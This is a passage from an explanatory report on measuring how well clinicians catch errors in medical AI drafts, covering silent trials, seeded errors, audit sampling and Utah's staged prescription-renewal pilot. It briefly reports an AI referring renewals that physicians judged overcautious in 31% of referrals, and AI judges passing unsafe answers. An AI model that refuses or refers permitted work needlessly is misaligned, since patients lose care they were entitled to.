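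### Reader studies and randomised trials

In a reader study, clinicians all work through the same set of cases with known answers. Many of the miss rates in medicine come from such studies. They are fairly cheap, and the researchers can include as many model errors as they need and add a comparison group that works without the model. They can measure *i* as well as *m* if they also score the cases in which the model was right.

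A reader study can't reproduce a working day, and it may not reproduce the model's input either. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that in live ultrasound scanning the operator selects the images that the AI receives. A study of saved images omits that step, so *e* could differ in the clinic. Li and Wang also warn against confusing calculated benefits with observed ones. The AI ThyNet was better than radiologists at telling harmless thyroid lumps from cancers, but the reported reduction in biopsies came from a simulation.

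Randomised trials can show what happens to patients. The trials at Penda Health and in Swedish breast screening did so, but they randomised access to the AI rather than human review. To measure what reviewers add to the AI, a trial would have to send some outputs through a reviewer and others straight to the patient. Such a trial is defensible only where the model is already thought safe enough to use without review, perhaps for appointment reminders.

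A hospital can more easily randomise the conditions of review. It could give some doctors 20 drafts a day and others 60, or have some doctors note their own view before they see the draft. It could then compare the share of errors each group misses. Comparing injuries would take far more patients. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious injuries from two per 1,000 patients to one.

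### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases, but nobody involved in the patients' care sees its output. Researchers later compare the output with the right answers. This gives a hospital *e* for its own patients and prompt before the model can hurt anyone. It also shows whether the model makes mistakes on the same cases as unaided clinicians. Penda's shadow mode was a silent trial that ran alongside a live one.

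A silent trial cannot measure *m* or *i*, because nobody reviews the output. It also raises an ethical problem, since the unseen output may correctly warn of something the clinician has missed. The researchers need to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at urgent warnings, and how soon.

### Seeded errors in live work

Airports have long tested baggage screeners during their normal work. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. It then displays a message that the image was a test. This gives the airport a running estimate of how often its screeners miss threats, which real bombs are too rare to provide.

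A clinic could do something similar with draft replies. Software would alter a small share of sound drafts, for example by deleting the sentence that tells the patient to go to hospital. If the doctor clicked "send" without restoring the advice, the software would hold the reply, explain the test and show the original draft. The share of altered drafts that doctors tried to send uncorrected would be *m* for that kind of error under the clinic's real workload.

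The figure's accuracy depends on which errors testers plant. A gun looks much the same in any suitcase, whereas a missing sentence may be dangerous for one patient and irrelevant to another. The planted errors should copy mistakes the model makes, in roughly the same proportions, and a silent trial can supply examples. Testers should also plant few errors, because frequent ones make reviewers more alert than usual.

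To measure *i*, experts have to examine what reviewers do to sound drafts, because seeding doesn't measure it. If they find that reviewers introduced no errors into 300 such drafts, the clinic can be about 95% confident that *i* is below 1%.

### How many seeded errors are enough

The number of seeded errors needed depends on the expected miss rate and on the margin of error that the clinic can accept. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d*, the usual approximation is:

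number of errors = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *d*²

| Margin | If *m* is about 50% | If *m* is about 20% | If *m* is about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 percentage points | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| ± 5 percentage points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| ± 3 percentage points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |

A clinic that does not know what to expect should use the 50% column, which gives the largest numbers. Suppose its 20 doctors each start from 20 drafts a day, and the clinic seeds an error in one draft in 100. That makes four seeded errors a day, so the clinic would have 97 after about five weeks and 385 after about 19.

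The formula treats each error as an independent test, but results from the same doctor are correlated, because a careless doctor tends to miss several errors. If 20 doctors see 20 errors each and that correlation is 0.1, the 400 errors give only as much information as about 138 independent ones. With an *m* of about 50%, the margin grows from 5 points to about 8. Testing more doctors with fewer errors each would give a more precise estimate from the same total number of errors.

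These numbers are for a single miss rate. A clinic that wants separate rates for urgent errors, or for patients who write in a second language, needs about that many more seeded errors for each group.

### Is it right to plant errors in patient care?

If the software failed to hold a reply, a patient would receive deliberately bad advice. Even when it worked, the patient would wait longer for an answer, which could harm a child with ketoacidosis. The trial by Strom and colleagues was stopped early because its safeguard had delayed necessary treatment.

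A clinic can reduce the danger by seeding errors only in replies to messages that a nurse has already judged not to be urgent. But it then learns nothing about urgent errors, which matter most. To test those, it could put messages from invented patients into the real inbox. A reply to an invented patient can't hurt anyone, but the test still uses time that real patients need. At two minutes each, 385 invented messages would take doctors nearly 13 hours.

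Doctors can agree to the testing in general without knowing which drafts are tests. Patients have more reason to object, so an ethics committee that includes patients should decide whether the clinic may alter drafts of replies to them. The committee should also weigh the harm of not testing. If doctors miss two thirds of dangerous drafts, patients already bear that risk without anyone at the clinic knowing.

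The clinic should be slow to use the results against individuals. A handful of seeded errors is too few to distinguish a weak reviewer from an unlucky one, and doctors who fear punishment may reject sound drafts to be safe, which could raise *i*.

### When people know about the test

People take extra care when they know they are being tested. Keeping the test secret would avoid this, but staff who found out might stop trusting both the drafts and their managers.

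Airports largely avoid the problem by testing screeners continuously. Screeners always know that the next threat may be a test, so any extra care is part of their normal work, and the measured miss rate reflects how they normally perform. A hospital that seeds errors for a month and then stops can't assume that its doctors will stay as careful. It would have to keep seeding errors at a low rate or treat the result as optimistic.

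The hospital can also check how much announcing the test changed doctors' behaviour. If they spent an average of 25 seconds on each draft before the announcement and 50 seconds afterwards, their miss rate during the test is probably lower than usual. More directly, experts can look for the model's own errors in replies from both periods to see whether doctors caught a larger share once they knew about the test.

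### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

Hospitals can also learn from ordinary work, because their software logs which drafts doctors accept or reject. Experts can judge those decisions afterwards, as researchers have done with overridden drug alerts. But they can't estimate *m* from overrides alone, because all the missed errors are in the outputs that the reviewer approved.

Imagine that doctors accept 910 of 1,000 drafts and reject 90. Experts examine the rejected drafts and find that 40 were harmful. If the experts stop there, they will have counted the harmful drafts the doctors caught but none of those the doctors missed. If they also examine a random 182 of the accepted drafts, one in five, and find six harmful ones, then about 30 of the 910 were probably harmful. The doctors would then have missed about 30 of 70 harmful drafts, a miss rate of 43%. Because the sample contained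 only six harmful drafts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the hospital might want a larger sample.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this safeguard for AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. When disagreements trigger further review, they want experts to review a random sample of agreements too, because both sides may have made the same mistake. Their invented example has two sets of 100 notes. In each set, the judge passes five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes. Yet it catches 90% of the unsafe notes in the set that has 50 of them, and none in the set that has only five.

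They also want auditors not to know the judge's verdict, and cite the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. The same precaution makes sense when the first verdict is a doctor's. A hospital can mix accepted and rejected drafts and remove any sign of which is which. The draft may still sway auditors, so it helps if they write down what a safe reply must contain before reading the draft.

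A hospital may want to use an AI judge because expert auditors are expensive and clinicians can't check every note. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. But AI judges are weak at noticing what is missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that eight designs of judge did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't help much. Performance partly recovered when the judge checked each fact in the transcript against the note. In a separate evaluation of paediatric advice, when AI judges were asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

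### Staged release in Utah

An organisation can start by reviewing every output and relax the review as evidence builds. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic is a public example. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. Utah has a similar agreement with another company, Legion, for which the Utah Department of Commerce lists pass marks.

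| Phase | What Doctronic's physicians review | Agreement with physicians that Legion's AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% on the first 250 requests |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Over 99% on the next 1,000 requests |
| 3 | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | No figure given |

The agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs, not for each class of drug, and requires review of every renewal in the second phase. Some news reports describe these terms differently.

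The Doctronic agreement says what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that the system must show "consistent safety" before the second phase begins.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic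 had rated none of the disagreements as more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state had started an independent review.

The 91% approval rate would fail Legion's pass mark. A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned and approved most of them, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second physician did not review the renewals the first had approved. If a second physician had reviewed those too and questioned 9% of them, the same rate as the first, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of all renewals.

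A worse flaw of a pass mark based on agreement is that careless reviewers help the AI pass. Suppose an AI makes harmful recommendations in 10 of 250 cases. If physicians catch nine of them, they agree with the AI 96.4% of the time, so the AI fails Legion's test. If they catch only three, they agree 98.8% of the time, so the AI passes and the state would remove prior review because the physicians had reviewed poorly.

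Physicians in the first phase protect patients and also measure the AI, so the state needs to know how accurate they are. Seeding the renewals they review with known errors would help measure this. If physicians reject 3% of renewals as harmful, and a seeding test shows that they catch half of all harmful ones, then *e* is about 6%.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused on the grounds that a physician reviewed every refill decision, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". Physician review provides some protection, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much.

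The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a hospital may have stopped a drug at a recent visit while the pharmacy database still lists the prescription as active. If neither the AI nor the physician knows about the visit, both may approve the renewal, and the pilot would count that as agreement. Auditors would need the patient's full record to find the mistake. The memorandum recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to link their records.

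In a June 2026 letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for evaluations of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or affects underserved groups differently.

Utah has a reasonable answer to some of its critics. According to its memorandum, a covering clinician in ordinary primary care often approves refills from a queue with little individual review. Comparing the AI with an ideal doctor would therefore be unfair. But nobody has good national figures on how carefully clinicians review refills, so Utah would also have to measure existing care. It could send the same auditors a sample of ordinary renewals, without telling them which renewals came from the AI.

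The first phase also has only 250 patients for the roughly 190 drugs on the list, little more than one per drug. Even if careful auditors found no harmful recommendations among those patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250 patients, it could be up to about 0.24%. These rates are averages across all the drugs, so a fault affecting one rarely used drug could escape notice in both phases.

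Monthly samples could also miss a fault. If it affected ten renewals a month, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%.

It therefore makes sense to relax review at different speeds for different drugs. The memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For three drugs that can cause bleeding, it proposes a physician visit at about 90 days and screening questions before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a physician.

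A staged release should also be reversible. Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what results would make them withdraw a change. They also suggest using a cumulative sum chart, a running total that has been used for years to monitor surgeons' results. Each result that is worse than expected raises the total and each better one lowers it, so a steady decline crosses a preset limit before it would show up in an annual average. A clinic could keep such a chart of seeded errors and bring back prior review when the total crosses the limit.

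### What an assessment should report

- *e*, *m* and *i* for each grade of severity, with margins of error and the number of cases and reviewers behind each
- The model version, the prompt, the screen that reviewers saw and the patients included
- Whether the errors were the model's own or seeded, and how many were omissions
- Who decided the right answers, what records they used, and whether they knew the model's output or the reviewer's verdict
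- The reviewers' training, and what they knew about the test
- How many outputs each reviewer handled per day, on busy days as well as average ones
- Time per case, including the share of approvals too quick for anyone to have read the output
- The error rates of the model alone and of existing care
- The result that would trigger a new test or bring back stricter review
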